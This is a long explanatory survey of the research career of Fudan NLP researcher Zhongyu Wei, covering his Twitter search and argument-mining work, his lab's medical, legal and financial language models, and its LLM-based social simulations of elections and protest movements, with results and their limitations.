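# The career and research of Zhongyu Wei

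## Training in Hong Kong and Dallas: social media and persuasion

Zhongyu Wei (魏忠钰) is an associate professor in the School of Data Science at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he directs the Data Intelligence and Social Computing lab (Fudan DISC). He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse and produce human language. According to Fudan's staff profile *Wei Zhongyu* (2021), he received his doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2014 and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas before he joined Fudan. Most of his early papers are about Twitter, news and online debate. He later worked on medicine, law, simulated societies and the values of language models.

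Most NLP systems learn from examples. During Wei's training, these were usually annotated data, meaning texts that people had labeled with the right answer, such as a tweet marked as relevant or irrelevant to a search. Researchers chose by hand which measurable properties of a text, called features, a program should use, such as its length or the number of words it shared with a headline. The program then learned from the annotated examples how much weight to give each feature. Large language models (LLMs) have since replaced much of this manual work. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then adapt it to follow instructions. They may also fine-tune it for a particular job, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Wei's papers from Hong Kong and Dallas predate this approach, and they are interesting partly because they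 show which features worked.

### Searching and summarising Twitter

Two co-authors accompany Wei through the Hong Kong years: Kam-Fai Wong of the Chinese University and Wei Gao, who by 2014 was at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. At least one of them co-wrote all but one of the papers from 2011 to 2014 in dblp's *Zhongyu Wei*, his entry in a computer science bibliography. (The entry needs some care, because it seems to mix in namesakes. A 2019 article on inspecting component assemblies is probably someone else's.)

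Their early joint work included search on Twitter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation made up of shared tasks, which are public contests where teams solve the same problem on the same data. In 2011 TREC added a track for microblogs, short public posts such as tweets. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2011), 59 groups worked with about 16 million tweets from two weeks of early 2011 and 50 queries, each with a time attached. For each query, a system had to find relevant tweets from before that time and list them newest first.

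Twitter then limited posts to 140 characters, which made them hard to search. Search engines of the period largely matched the words of a query with the words of a document. A long web page about a storm will probably contain whichever word the searcher picked, but a tweet about the same storm may not. Tweets also don't repeat their important words, so counting those words helps little. According to one team's paper in the NIST volume, 25.9% of the tweets returned by the median run were relevant.

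The Hong Kong team's entry, described in *Exploring tweets normalization and query time sensitivity for Twitter search* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2011), converted ill-formed words into standard ones so that they could match a query. It also separated queries about a dated event from those for which time hardly mattered. For a dated event, the system adjusted each tweet's score with a decay factor tied to the date when the event should have happened, then re-ranked the list.

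The entry beat both its baseline and the median of all runs. Wei and colleagues found that the re-ranking by itself clearly raised precision among the top 5, 10 and 20 results but lowered precision among the top 30, the track's official measure, by 0.0164. The re-ranking might still help someone who reads only the first screen of results.

Wei kept entering the track. dblp lists a 2012 paper with Gao and Wong on time-sensitive search and filtering, followed by entries in 2013 and 2014 with a team from the Qatar institute that included Walid Magdy.

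With Yulan He, an NLP researcher in Britain, Wei moved from finding posts to studying what people do in them. In 2013 they published a case study of how mainstream media behaved on Twitter around a UK general election, with Gao and Wong among the co-authors. That year they also published two papers with Rebecca Ferguson and Simon Buckingham Shum on exploratory dialogue in online learning, in which learners give reasons, challenge one another's and build on them. One of the two papers uses self-training, a technique for when annotated data are scarce. A program learns from a few annotated examples, labels new text, and then learns again from the labels with the highest confidence scores. Exploratory dialogue is close to argument, the subject Wei took up in Dallas.

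The fullest piece of work from the end of Wei's doctorate is about news highlights. Editors at CNN and USA Today wrote three or four short "story highlights" by hand for some articles. Programs that tried to do the same mostly copied whole sentences from the article. They were bad at choosing which ones (in earlier evaluations, sophisticated summarisers could not clearly beat a program that took the opening sentences), and the sentences were too long. In *Utilizing Microblogs for Automatic News Highlights Extraction*, Wei and Gao (2014) suggested that tweets linking to an article might help with both problems, because what readers pass on can indicate what matters in the story, and the length limit forces them to shorten it.

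Wei did this work as an intern at the Qatar institute. No suitable data existed, so he and Gao picked 17 news events, including the Boston bombing and the Edward Snowden leaks, and collected 121 articles with 455 highlights and 78,419 linked tweets. They tried to remove tweets that merely copied a headline or a highlight, because a program could have found the answers in them. The average lengths already supported their idea, with 13.2 tokens (roughly, words) in a highlight, 16.0 in a tweet and 21.0 in a news sentence.

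They treated the choice of highlights as a ranking problem. For training, they scored each candidate sentence by its best match with any of the editors' highlights. They measured the match with the ROUGE-1 F-score, which counts shared single words and balances how much of the candidate appears in the highlight against how much of the highlight the candidate covers. They then trained a learning algorithm on pairs of candidates, one better than the other, to find which features distinguished them. Some features described the sentence itself, such as its position in the article, and others described its similarity to the tweets. The program selected the four top-ranked candidates.

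Using the article's opening sentences as highlights gave an F-score of 0.263. The ranker scored 0.256 without tweets and 0.292 with them. Wei and Gao also chose tweets as the highlights, using the article to help rank them, which gave 0.295. Four tweets averaged 55 tokens, while four news sentences averaged 91 and the editors' own highlights about 50.

The gains were statistically significant, though on a small set of heavily tweeted stories. Popularity on Twitter is a useful sign of a sentence's importance, but readers and editors do not always choose the same sentences. On an article about a balloon crash in Egypt, the tweets helped the program find the sentence about a governor banning balloon flights, which an editor had also chosen. The paper also describes an error on an article about Snowden, where the program added a quotation about privacy that Twitter users had picked up and dropped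 the sentence about Snowden's early job as a security guard, which was one of the highlights.

### Argument and persuasion

At Dallas, Wei worked in the Human Language Technology Research Institute, mainly with Yang Liu. Their first papers together continued his work on news. *Using Tweets to Help Sentence Compression for News Highlights Generation* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2015) presented a method for shortening sentences that were too long. The method represented a sentence as a tree of grammatical links between its words and used tweets to weight those links, which helped decide what to keep. Wei and colleagues reported significantly better summaries than the same kind of compression produced without tweets. Gao was also a co-author, continuing the collaboration that began in Hong Kong.

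At Dallas, Wei began working on argument mining, which involves finding claims, reasons and their relations in text, and judging how persuasive they are. In "the city should close this street to cars, because children walk to school along it", the words before the comma are a claim and the words after it are a reason, or premise. A program that marks these parts can then estimate how much of a post is argument and determine whether the argument is relevant to what the other person wrote.

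Wei, Liu and Li (2016), in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, studied those questions using Change My View, a forum on Reddit where a user posts an opinion and others try to change the user's mind. Readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's karma is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Someone whose mind a comment has changed can award it a "delta". The data came from researchers at the University of Washington and covered January 2014 to January 2015. Wei and his co-authors kept the threads with more than 100 comments, which left 1,785 threads and 374,472 comments by 32,639 people.

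Chenhao Tan and colleagues had used deltas, which mark a changed mind, to measure persuasion in an earlier study of the same forum. Wei's team instead used karma, which comes from votes, because only 0.5% of the comments had a delta and a good argument may fail to persuade the one person who started the thread. They found that 78.7% of the comments with a delta had more karma than the median for their thread, so the two measures are loosely related.

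Karma depends partly on timing. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, and comments that arrived after the first 30 averaged less than one point. To limit this effect, the team ranked only the first ten comments in each thread. They also sorted karma into seven bands and trained the ranker only on pairs of comments from different bands. For example, they used a pair with 40 and 4 points but left out a pair with 15 and 12, which fell in the same band.

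The features fell into three groups:

- **Surface text:** length, punctuation, web links and the variety of words.
- **Social interaction:** the number of replies a comment drew and its place in the tree of replies.
- **Argument:** the share of sentences that a separate classifier judged argumentative, counts of modal verbs and of connectives such as "because", similarity to the original post and to the comment it answered, and similarity to earlier comments as a check on originality.

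The score was NDCG, which is higher when the best comments are nearer the top and reaches 1 when the order is perfect. The number after the @ sign is how many of the top positions count.

| Ranking based on | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.258 | 0.440 | 0.564 |
| Author's reputation | 0.382 | 0.567 | 0.664 |
| Order of posting | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.689 |
| Surface text | 0.372 | 0.558 | 0.658 |
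| Social interaction | 0.475 | 0.650 | 0.718 |
| Argument | 0.475 | 0.652 | 0.725 |
| All three groups | 0.508 | 0.676 | 0.743 |
| All three, plus reputation and order | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.752 |

Surface features did worse than a comment's author or posting time alone. The team guessed that moderators keep the forum's writing good enough that style hardly distinguishes one comment from another. Argument features did best of the three groups, which is the result the team emphasized. They beat surface features by a large and significant margin but social features by only a tiny one, and they had no lead over social features at the first position.

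The argument features that compared a comment with the rest of the discussion helped more than those that described the comment alone. The comparison was a simple one, based on how often the same words occurred, so the program had probably picked up mostly on relevance and originality, and rather little on how claims and reasons fit together. Wei and his co-authors said that their modelling of argument was only lexical and needed to improve.

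In another experiment the program still ranked the first ten comments but was given more of the thread that followed. The scores for text and argument features did not change, since later comments do not alter those features. The score for social features rose steadily and passed the argument score once the thread had more than 20 comments. This result is useful for highlighting good comments during a discussion, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion, because replies and votes both depend on how many people saw a comment. Posting order alone scored 0.689 even among the first ten comments, so some of what the study measures as persuasiveness must be visibility.

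The paper lists Wei at both Fudan and Dallas, so he had taken up the Shanghai post by August 2016. Its plans for further work included collecting pairs of opposing arguments on a topic, from which a program could learn to produce counter-arguments. Wei kept working with Liu after the move, and in 2018 they published a neural-network model of how the arguments in one comment answer those in another. Other researchers were also using neural networks. *Changing Views* (2019) reports that a deep-learning model for detecting persuasion in online discussions did some argument mining implicitly, without hand-made features for it. Researchers can now give an LLM the text of a whole debate and ask which side argued better, and in 2024 Wei and his colleagues published Debatrix, an LLM-based debate judge.

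## The DISC lab at Fudan: people and specialist language models

Wei was at Fudan by August 2016 and was publishing from the School of Data Science by July 2018. Fudan University's profile of him, dated March 2021, mentions the lab, so the lab had probably started by then. The profile does not give the year he was appointed or the year the lab began.

Wei also belongs to a larger NLP group at Fudan under Xuanjing Huang, a professor in the School of Computer Science. He is an affiliated researcher at the university's Research Institute of Intelligent Complex Systems. The lab is linked to the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which works on AI education and research. Xinnong Zhang is a doctoral student at both the lab and the institute, according to Zhang's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

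### Collaborators and students

Huang co-authored papers in nearly every area of the lab's work. Qi Zhang often wrote with Huang and Wei, including papers on matching arguments with their replies, judging rumours and solving maths word problems. All three were in the large team that developed TextFlint (2021), a toolkit for testing how robust NLP programs are.

Wei's other collaborators listed in dblp worked with him on particular subjects. He and Jiajie Peng, of Northwestern Polytechnical University, worked on biomedical problems, such as predicting which molecules a drug will act on, and later on medical dialogue. His papers with Nan Duan, from 2020 to 2023, are mostly about language models. One of them, K-Adapter, describes a way to add knowledge to an existing model through small extra modules. Wei and Jiebo Luo have published on social media, including a study of how people and models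 differ in their use of emoji. Siming Chen, an associate professor in Wei's school, works on visual analytics, which uses interactive displays to help people explore data. Chen and Wei have published on visual explanations for question-answering programs and on a display for following simulated social media events.

Several younger members have moved on or worked elsewhere for a time. Zhihao Fan wrote with Wei from 2018, mostly on linking images with text, and was at Alibaba by early 2024. Wei Chen, who led much of the medical work, moved to Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 2023 and kept publishing with the lab. Siyuan Wang first worked on programs that generate questions, then on logical reasoning, and in 2024 published with Xiang Ren and Yejin Choi on whether LLMs can reason with rules. Xinyi Mou works on political language and simulated societies. Mou's page lists visits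 to Tsinghua University and to King's College London, hosted there by Yulan He, Wei's co-author from the years of Twitter research. Mou finished the London visit in April 2026 and was still Wei's doctoral student.

### A program that asks about symptoms

Wei's earliest medical paper in dblp, from 2017, is about detecting infections from electronic medical records. Such records are expensive to collect because they build up through tests and repeated conversations with doctors. In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (2018), Liu, Wei and colleagues tried to gather some of the information by having a program question the patient. Kam-Fai Wong, from Wei's Hong Kong years, was a co-author.

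The team took 710 records from the children's section of Baidu's online health forum. Each contained a parent's opening description, the conversation that followed and the doctor's diagnosis of bronchitis, diarrhea, functional dyspepsia (indigestion with no visible cause) or an upper respiratory infection. Three annotators, one of them with medical training, marked every symptom and whether the child had it. Medical experts then linked the phrases to standard terms, so that "loose bowels" and "diarrhea" counted as the same symptom. This gave 144 symptoms, and the team kept the 67 that occurred at least ten times.

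Liu and colleagues called the symptoms in the opening description "explicit" and those that came out only in conversation "implicit". A standard classifier identified the illness in 59% of cases from the explicit symptoms and in 71% from both kinds. The dialogue system had to start from the explicit symptoms and find the others by asking.

It practised on simulated patients, one for each record. A simulated patient opens with the explicit symptoms and answers each question with yes, no or not sure. The system learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with points: 44 for a correct diagnosis, minus 22 for a wrong one or for reaching the limit of 22 turns, and minus 1 for every turn. A neural network estimated a quantity called Q(s, a), the total points to expect from taking action a, such as asking about fever or naming bronchitis, when the conversation is in state s. After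 each step, training moved the estimate closer to this target:

target = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the best action a′ available in s′. The factor 0.9 makes later points worth less than immediate ones. Under these rules, a system with a 60% chance of naming the right illness should ask another question only if the answer would, on average, raise that chance by at least four or five percentage points.

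The system diagnosed 65% of the 142 test records correctly, after an average of about five turns. A system with handwritten rules scored 23%, but that is a weak baseline, since always naming the most common illness would be right for about 28% of the whole dataset. The classifiers, at 59% and 71%, are a better comparison. The system's accuracy was about halfway between them, and its lead over the lower figure amounts to roughly nine children in this small test set. Even when given every symptom, the classifier recognised only 34% of the dyspepsia cases, compared with 93% of the bronchitis cases.

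The simulated patients were also limited because they answered "not sure" about any symptom missing from the record. A good question therefore brought no benefit if the real doctor had never asked it.

Covering more diseases adds more symptoms, which gives the system more possible questions to choose from at each turn. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) split the decision between two levels, with a "master" model choosing whether to call one of several symptom checkers or a disease classifier. The paper reported higher accuracy than existing systems on both real and synthetic data. The lab kept the simulated patient in *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022), which scored programs on how many implicit symptoms they found, how often they were right and how many turns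 they took.

### DISC-MedLLM

The 2018 system chose symptoms from a fixed list and used templates to turn its choices into sentences. LLMs can converse freely, but according to *DISC-MedLLM* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), general-purpose ones made up facts when used as doctors and tended to give a long answer immediately, when a doctor would first have asked for more detail. To correct both problems, the team fine-tuned Baichuan-13B, an openly available Chinese model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

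The medical training set had more than 470,000 examples. About 420,000 were real exchanges between doctors and patients on online forums, rewritten by GPT-3.5. The team instructed it to remove slang, keep the key points of the doctor's answer, explain them more fully, and drop or change anything an AI doctor should not say, such as an offer to look at a scan. Another 50,000 came from a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about diseases, drugs and symptoms, which GPT-3.5 turned into questions and answers. For the last 2,000, the team selected varied conversations by hand, had GPT-4 rewrite a few, corrected those, and gave them to GPT-3.5 as examples for rewriting the rest. The team trained the model on the large sets first, then on the 2,000 selected conversations and 1,000 general instructions.

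The medical knowledge was meant to come from doctors and the database, with GPT-3.5 supplying only the style. In practice, GPT-3.5 could also add explanations that Bao and colleagues regarded as non-essential, such as the causes of a condition. These are still medical claims, and any mistakes in them would have gone into the training data.

Bao and colleagues tested DISC-MedLLM on 1,632 multiple-choice questions from Chinese medical licensing and postgraduate entrance exams. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 39.8%, compared with 28.9% for HuatuoGPT, a medical model of the same size, and 49.6% for GPT-3.5. Without worked examples it scored 37.6%, slightly below the 38.7% of Baichuan's general chat model. On these exam questions, then, the medical fine-tuning did not reliably improve on a general model from the same family.

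To test consultations, GPT-3.5 played the patient for three rounds and GPT-4 graded the model playing the doctor from 1 to 5 on proactivity, accuracy, helpfulness and language. On 73 detailed clinical cases, DISC-MedLLM had the best average, 4.69, but was practically tied with HuatuoGPT at 4.68 and GPT-4 at 4.64. It came first for proactivity, with 4.64 against 4.15 for GPT-4, but next to last for accuracy, with 4.47 against 4.70. Its training had done more for its ability to ask questions than for its medical knowledge. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 led in two other sets of 120 cases each, where patients mostly arrived with a clear request.

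### AI Hospital

A three-round consultation with a simulated patient is short and includes no blood tests or X-rays. *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fuller consultation using LLM agents, programs in which an LLM chooses actions, in this case while playing a role. Fan led the work from Alibaba, and Wei, Siyuan Wang and Wei Chen were among the co-authors.

Fan and colleagues started with 506 Chinese medical records and divided each one between a simulated patient and an examiner. The patient received the symptoms, history and habits. The examiner received the test results and released each one only when someone asked for that test. The model being tested played the doctor and started with no information. After the consultation, the doctor wrote a report, and a chief physician with access to the whole record graded each part of it on a four-point scale. GPT-3.5 played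 the patient and the examiner, and GPT-4 played the chief physician. The researchers also gave GPT-4 all of the patient's information except the diagnosis at once, to see how well it could do without having to ask for it.

| Doctor | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 17.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (34 billion parameters) | 68.4 | 30.3 | 25.2 | 21.3 |
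| GPT-4 | 69.0 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Three models conferring | 80.3 | 49.6 | 39.6 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4 with the full information | given | given | 58.9 | 53.2 |

The scores run from 0 to 100. GPT-4's diagnosis score in conversation was half its score with the full information. The models found most of the symptoms but were poor at ordering tests. Fan and colleagues reviewed 219 cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis got the lowest grade. In 99, it had left out a test it needed, such as an ultrasound that would have shown gallstones. In 52, it had identified a complication but missed the underlying disease, for example treating a swollen foot and overlooking diabetes. The other 68 were errors of judgment, which could happen even with all the evidence available.

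The size of the gap depends on the measure. Fan and colleagues also used standard disease codes to match the diseases named in each report against those in the record. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 30.3 in conversation, about two-thirds of the 46.9 it scored with the full information. GPT-4 was also the chief physician, so it was grading its own work, though with access to the record. If the record had no result for a test, the examiner reported that nothing was abnormal, which could mislead a careful doctor.

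Fan and colleagues also had several models see the same patient and confer. A moderator pointed out where their reports disagreed and checked the disputed facts with the patient and the examiner. Using two models without this dispute procedure raised the diagnosis score from 29.4 to 35.6. Adding the procedure raised it to 38.1, and adding a third model raised it to 39.6. Much of the benefit probably came from extra information, since the score for examinations almost doubled.

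DISC-MedLLM is missing from the results. Fan and colleagues included only one family of medical models, HuatuoGPT-II, because many others had lost so much of their ability to follow instructions during heavy fine-tuning on medicine that they could not play the doctor. The scores are for models from 2023 and early 2024, but other researchers later adopted the test. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) used 200 of the test's cases to evaluate o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

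### Law and finance

The lab used much the same method for Chinese law. In *DISC-LawLLM*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same Baichuan model on 403,000 examples, about a quarter of them general instructions. The legal examples covered tasks such as predicting judgments, summarising documents, answering the public's questions and passing exams. Co-author Yun Song, of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, has worked with Wei on several legal papers.

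The legal team wanted its model to reason in legal syllogisms, which start from the law that applies (the major premise), set out what happened (the minor premise) and derive the judgment from the two. The team used GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers into this form. Yue and colleagues also built a retrieval module, which searches a store of more than 50 categories of Chinese law for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model. When laws change, updating the store is much easier than retraining the model. Part of the training data paired questions with such passages to teach the model to use them.

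On multiple-choice questions from legal and professional exams, DISC-LawLLM averaged 37.1%, against 34.1% for GPT-3.5 and 30.8% for Baichuan's chat model. The clearest gain was on national judicial exam questions with more than one right answer, where it scored 19.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 10.6%. GPT-3.5 also graded written answers to 300 questions against reference answers. DISC-LawLLM had the best average, 3.39 out of 5, though Baichuan's chat model gave more complete answers.

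Yue and colleagues ran these comparisons with the retrieval module switched off, so the figures show the effect of fine-tuning but not how much retrieval helps. One of the answers they chose to display contradicts itself, which suggests that the model needed some help. Asked how public surveillance, a sentence served in the community, differs from short-term detention, the model first gave surveillance the shorter term, then listed three months to two years for surveillance and one to six months for detention.

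DISC-FinLLM, from October 2023, is the lab's financial language model. Wei Chen is the paper's first author, and its title describes a Chinese financial model "based on Multiple Experts Fine-tuning". In this approach, developers train separate components for different kinds of work, whereas DISC-MedLLM and DISC-LawLLM each use a single model for all their tasks. Zhongyu Wei also co-authored FinEval, a test of Chinese financial knowledge that appeared two months earlier. dblp lists two successors from 2025: FinTeam, in which several agents work together on financial tasks, and InsQABench, a set of test questions about insurance.

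### Medical and legal work since 2025

The lab had used simulated people mainly to train its early dialogue systems and to test LLMs. Two papers from 2025 also use them to help train LLMs. One simulates medical scenarios, following the steps of a hospital's service, to generate conversations as training data. The other, by Yue, Song, Wei and others, uses a multi-agent simulator to train language models for legal work that involves a lot of back-and-forth with a client. In July 2025, many of the same researchers released *Ready Jurist One*, a benchmark that puts legal agents into changing situations, unlike the fixed exam questions of 2023.

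The medical research has also expanded beyond typed text. EMGLLM (2025) produces diagnoses from electromyograms, which record the electrical activity of muscles. Wei and Wei Chen had first worked on this kind of diagnosis in 2020. *SpeechMedAssist* (January 2026) adapts speech language models, which process spoken language, to medical consultation.

Later that month Zhuohan Long, Zhijie Bao and Wei released *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, on how well models draw out evidence during an interactive diagnosis. Bao was first author on DISC-MedLLM. Reasoning models had by then become far better at working through a case once they had the facts. The paper is about getting those facts from the patient, which the 2018 system was built to do.

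## Simulated societies and the alignment of models with people's values

Each simulated patient in AI Hospital represented one person with a medical record. Since 2024, Wei's group has also used LLM agents to represent whole populations, such as a state's voters or the people tweeting about a protest. In this method, called social simulation, researchers use a computer model of many interacting people to study or predict group behaviour. Over the same period, the group has worked on training models to give the answers people want.

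The word "alignment" has a different meaning in each line of research. In simulation it means population fidelity, or how closely the answers and actions of simulated people match those of the real population. In the training of assistants it means value alignment, or fitting a model's behaviour to the preferences and values of the people it serves. Suppose 60% of a town's residents believe a false rumour that a vaccine is dangerous, and nearly all of them want to stay healthy. A model that plays the residents accurately will repeat the rumour 60% of the time, but those answers would be harmful advice from an assistant. An assistant serves the residents better by correcting the rumour, though a model that did this while playing them would make belief in the rumour look much rarer than it is.

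### Protest movements on Twitter

In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) simulated how Twitter users reacted to events in three movements: #MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the dispute over the US Supreme Court's reversal of the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade. Their system, HiSim, used LLM agents only for the most prominent users, because running an LLM for every user would have cost too much and a small share of users write most of the posts.

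For each event, the team chose 1,000 real users. Of these, 300 were "core" users, made up of the 100 whose posts drew the most retweets and 200 active people from their networks. GPT-3.5 was used to simulate each core user as an agent. Each agent had a memory and a profile based on the user's biography and earlier tweets, and it received news of the event and recent tweets from the accounts it followed. It could post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing.

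Each of the other 700 users was just a number between −1 (opposed) and 1 (supportive), which changed according to a formula. The team tried five formulas. The simplest, called bounded confidence, assumes that only opinions fairly close to a person's own can influence them:

change in aᵢ = α × (aⱼ − aᵢ) if |aⱼ − aᵢ| < ε, and otherwise 0

Here aᵢ is the user's attitude, aⱼ is the attitude of someone they encounter, α is the strength of the influence and ε is the largest gap between attitudes at which influence occurs. For #MeToo, the best-fitting values were α = 0.10 and ε = 0.30. If a user at 0.20 encounters someone at 0.40, the gap of 0.20 is within the limit, so the user moves by 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, to 0.22. Someone at 0.60 has no effect on this user, because the gap of 0.40 exceeds ε. An LLM and a sentiment tool scored the core users' posts on the same scale, so core users could influence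 ordinary ones. Ordinary users had no influence on core users.

The team fitted the formulas to one event or phase in each movement and tested them on a later one. In all 15 combinations of formula and movement, adding the LLM agents improved the correlation between the simulated and real average attitudes over time. With the bounded confidence formula on #MeToo, it rose from 0.48 to 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. But in 8 of the 15 combinations, the average strength of opinion moved further from the real figure. The #MeToo correlation of 0.70 fell to 0.44 when the team raised the LLM's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random.

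The evidence about individuals is weaker. When Mou and colleagues gave the core agents real situations, the agents took the same stance as the real user (support, neutral or oppose) in 97% of cases for #MeToo, 94% for Roe and 90% for Black Lives Matter. But almost everyone in the test data was supportive, so a program that always answered "support" would have scored 98%, 98% and 96%. Always guessing "retweet" would also have beaten the agents at predicting whether a user would retweet or write a new post.

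The team acknowledged that the agents struggled to write anything unsupportive. It also noted that reinforcement learning makes LLMs more polite, articulate and respectful than real people on social media. Training that improves LLMs as assistants can therefore make them less accurate at simulating an angry public.

### Simulated voters

In *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a much larger population but a simpler task, answering a poll. They collected 171 million tweets from 2020 and kept about a million users, with 30 tweets each. An LLM played a sample of these users in each state and answered questions about politics and the 2020 presidential election.

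Using Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, the simulation picked the right winner in 47 of the 51 contests in 2020 (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). That is only one more than repeating the 2016 map would have got right, since five states changed party between the two elections. The LLMs had also learned from text written after the 2020 election, and the team suspected that this had helped in one of its set-ups.

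A real forecast avoids that problem, and the team made one in October 2024. It had to use population data from 2020 and 2022, and it reported "a certain advantage" for Kamala Harris. The simulation was right about 12 of the 15 battleground states. Repeating the 2020 map would have got only nine right, so the simulation had predicted some of the change since 2020, including Donald Trump's gains in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. But it wrongly gave Harris Michigan, Pennsylvania and Nevada. It put her at 62% of the two-party vote in Nevada, where she got 48%.

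### SocioVerse

The following year the group turned this approach into a general framework. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined the million users from X (formerly Twitter) with 9.2 million from Rednote, a Chinese social media platform, in a pool containing about 71 million posts. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that runs Rednote.

Few users state their age, income or politics, so the team had to infer them. Several LLMs labelled a sample of users based on their posts, and seven human annotators checked the results. The majority vote of the LLMs agreed with the annotators 96% of the time on X and 85% on Rednote. The team then trained small classifiers on these labels and used them to label the whole pool. On test data, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75% for level of consumption to 95% for education.

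Social media users are not representative of a country's population. For the election, the team corrected for this with iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts one characteristic at a time. If women make up 40% of a sample but should make up 50%, the method multiplies the weight of every group of women by 1.25 and the weight of every group of men by 0.83. It then does the same for age, race, party and ideology. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the method repeats the cycle until the totals are close enough to their targets. The final sample met 888 of its 918 targets to within 5%.

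Finally, an LLM received each person's profile (and, for the election, some of their posts) and filled in a questionnaire. The team ran three tests. The errors in the table are root mean square errors, which show the typical size of an error but give large errors more weight.

| Test | Agents | Compared with | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 331,836 | Actual state results | 92% of winners correct; vote-share error of 3.7 percentage points |
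| Reaction to the release of ChatGPT | 20,000 | Simulated answers from users who had discussed it | Normalised error of 0.055 |
| Household spending in China | 16,000 | Official statistics | Normalised error of 0.026 |

The election was apparently the 2020 one again, since the tweets and survey data date from then. The team also tested how demographics and people's posts affected accuracy. In the battleground states, Qwen2.5-72B predicted 60% of winners correctly with random demographics and 80% with realistic ones, and adding posts left it at 80%. Posts did help a weaker model, Llama-3-70B, which went from 53% to 73%. Much of the accuracy thus came from getting the right mix of people, whose profiles already included their party. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues had compared their simulation with an older rule-based model in six states. Both predicted every winner correctly, with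 errors of 4.4 and 4.8 points.

The ChatGPT test is the weakest of the three because its "ground truth" also came from LLM agents. These agents played Rednote users who had discussed ChatGPT, and the team compared their answers with those of agents playing a wider group interested in technology. The two groups mostly agreed, but this does not show that either answered as real people would have.

The spending test did check the models against outside data, from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The models did worst on housing. The questionnaire may have made other items easier. Its options for food, for example, ran only from "below 500" to "above 1000" yuan a month, so it was hard to be far off.

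In all three tests the agents answered separately, without talking to one another, so the tests resembled opinion polls more than societies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they had implemented only part of their framework, which also allows for interviews, experiments and social media interaction.

### The limits of simulated people

Wei was also the corresponding author of *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which found much lower accuracy. The study used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. The researchers selected 5,000 of about 480,000 respondents, and 555 questions on ten subjects, such as religion, work and health. They told an LLM, for instance, that it was a 31-year-old Australian woman with a partner, a high school education and no religion, then compared its answers with the real woman's.

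The models were right 33% to 39% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. Letting a model reason before it answered raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. On religion and social inequality, the models were generally less accurate for respondents from Africa than for those from Europe, North America or Oceania.

In a similar test for ElectionSim, LLMs had matched about 75% of the answers of real American survey respondents. That test was easier, with about three options per question, partly because the team had reduced seven-point scales to three points.

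A simulator can predict individuals poorly and still represent the population well. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would answer yes to a question. A simulator that always answers yes is right 60% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. One that answers yes at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time, but it reproduces the group's 60/40 split. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at how answers were spread across the options, and found that LLMs' answers were generally more concentrated on the popular options than people's were. The ElectionSim team had found the same in its own data. Outside critics have also raised this lack of variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists it among recent criticisms, along with social biases inherited from training data and the difficulty of explaining an LLM's behavior.

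Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that even very realistic agents would not be enough to simulate a society. What people do depends on what they see, what the rules allow and what they give up with each choice. On a social media platform, for example, the ranking algorithm affects which opinions people come across. If a simulation leaves out these factors, or accidentally lets the order in which agents take turns determine them, its results may reflect the set-up rather than the people.

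Li and Tao use both HiSim and ElectionSim as examples. HiSim gives news of an event directly to the core users, which they say blurs the difference between information being available and people knowing about it. They credit ElectionSim with trying to match combinations of characteristics, not just separate totals. But demographics do not determine beliefs or incentives, so two simulated populations with identical statistics could respond differently to the same campaign. Li and Tao want researchers to specify who sees what, who acts when and how actions change the environment, then vary these one at a time and check that their conclusions also survive rewordings of the prompt.

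The group's papers partly address this objection. HiSim included real follower networks and Twitter-like timelines, and the team compared its results with users' actual behavior. SocioVerse has separate components for the social environment and the form of interaction, though much of this is still planned. The election studies also used real results as their test, a much better standard than whether an agent sounds human.

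This reply works better for predictions that someone can later check than for questions about what would happen if a platform changed its rules. Mou and colleagues used HiSim to compare three ways of breaking up echo chambers: showing people opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, and setting up public hashtags for debate. Opposing opinions produced the most toxic posts and the hashtags produced the fewest. The team had no real-world experiment to compare this with, so the result could reflect how people behave or how GPT-3.5 does.

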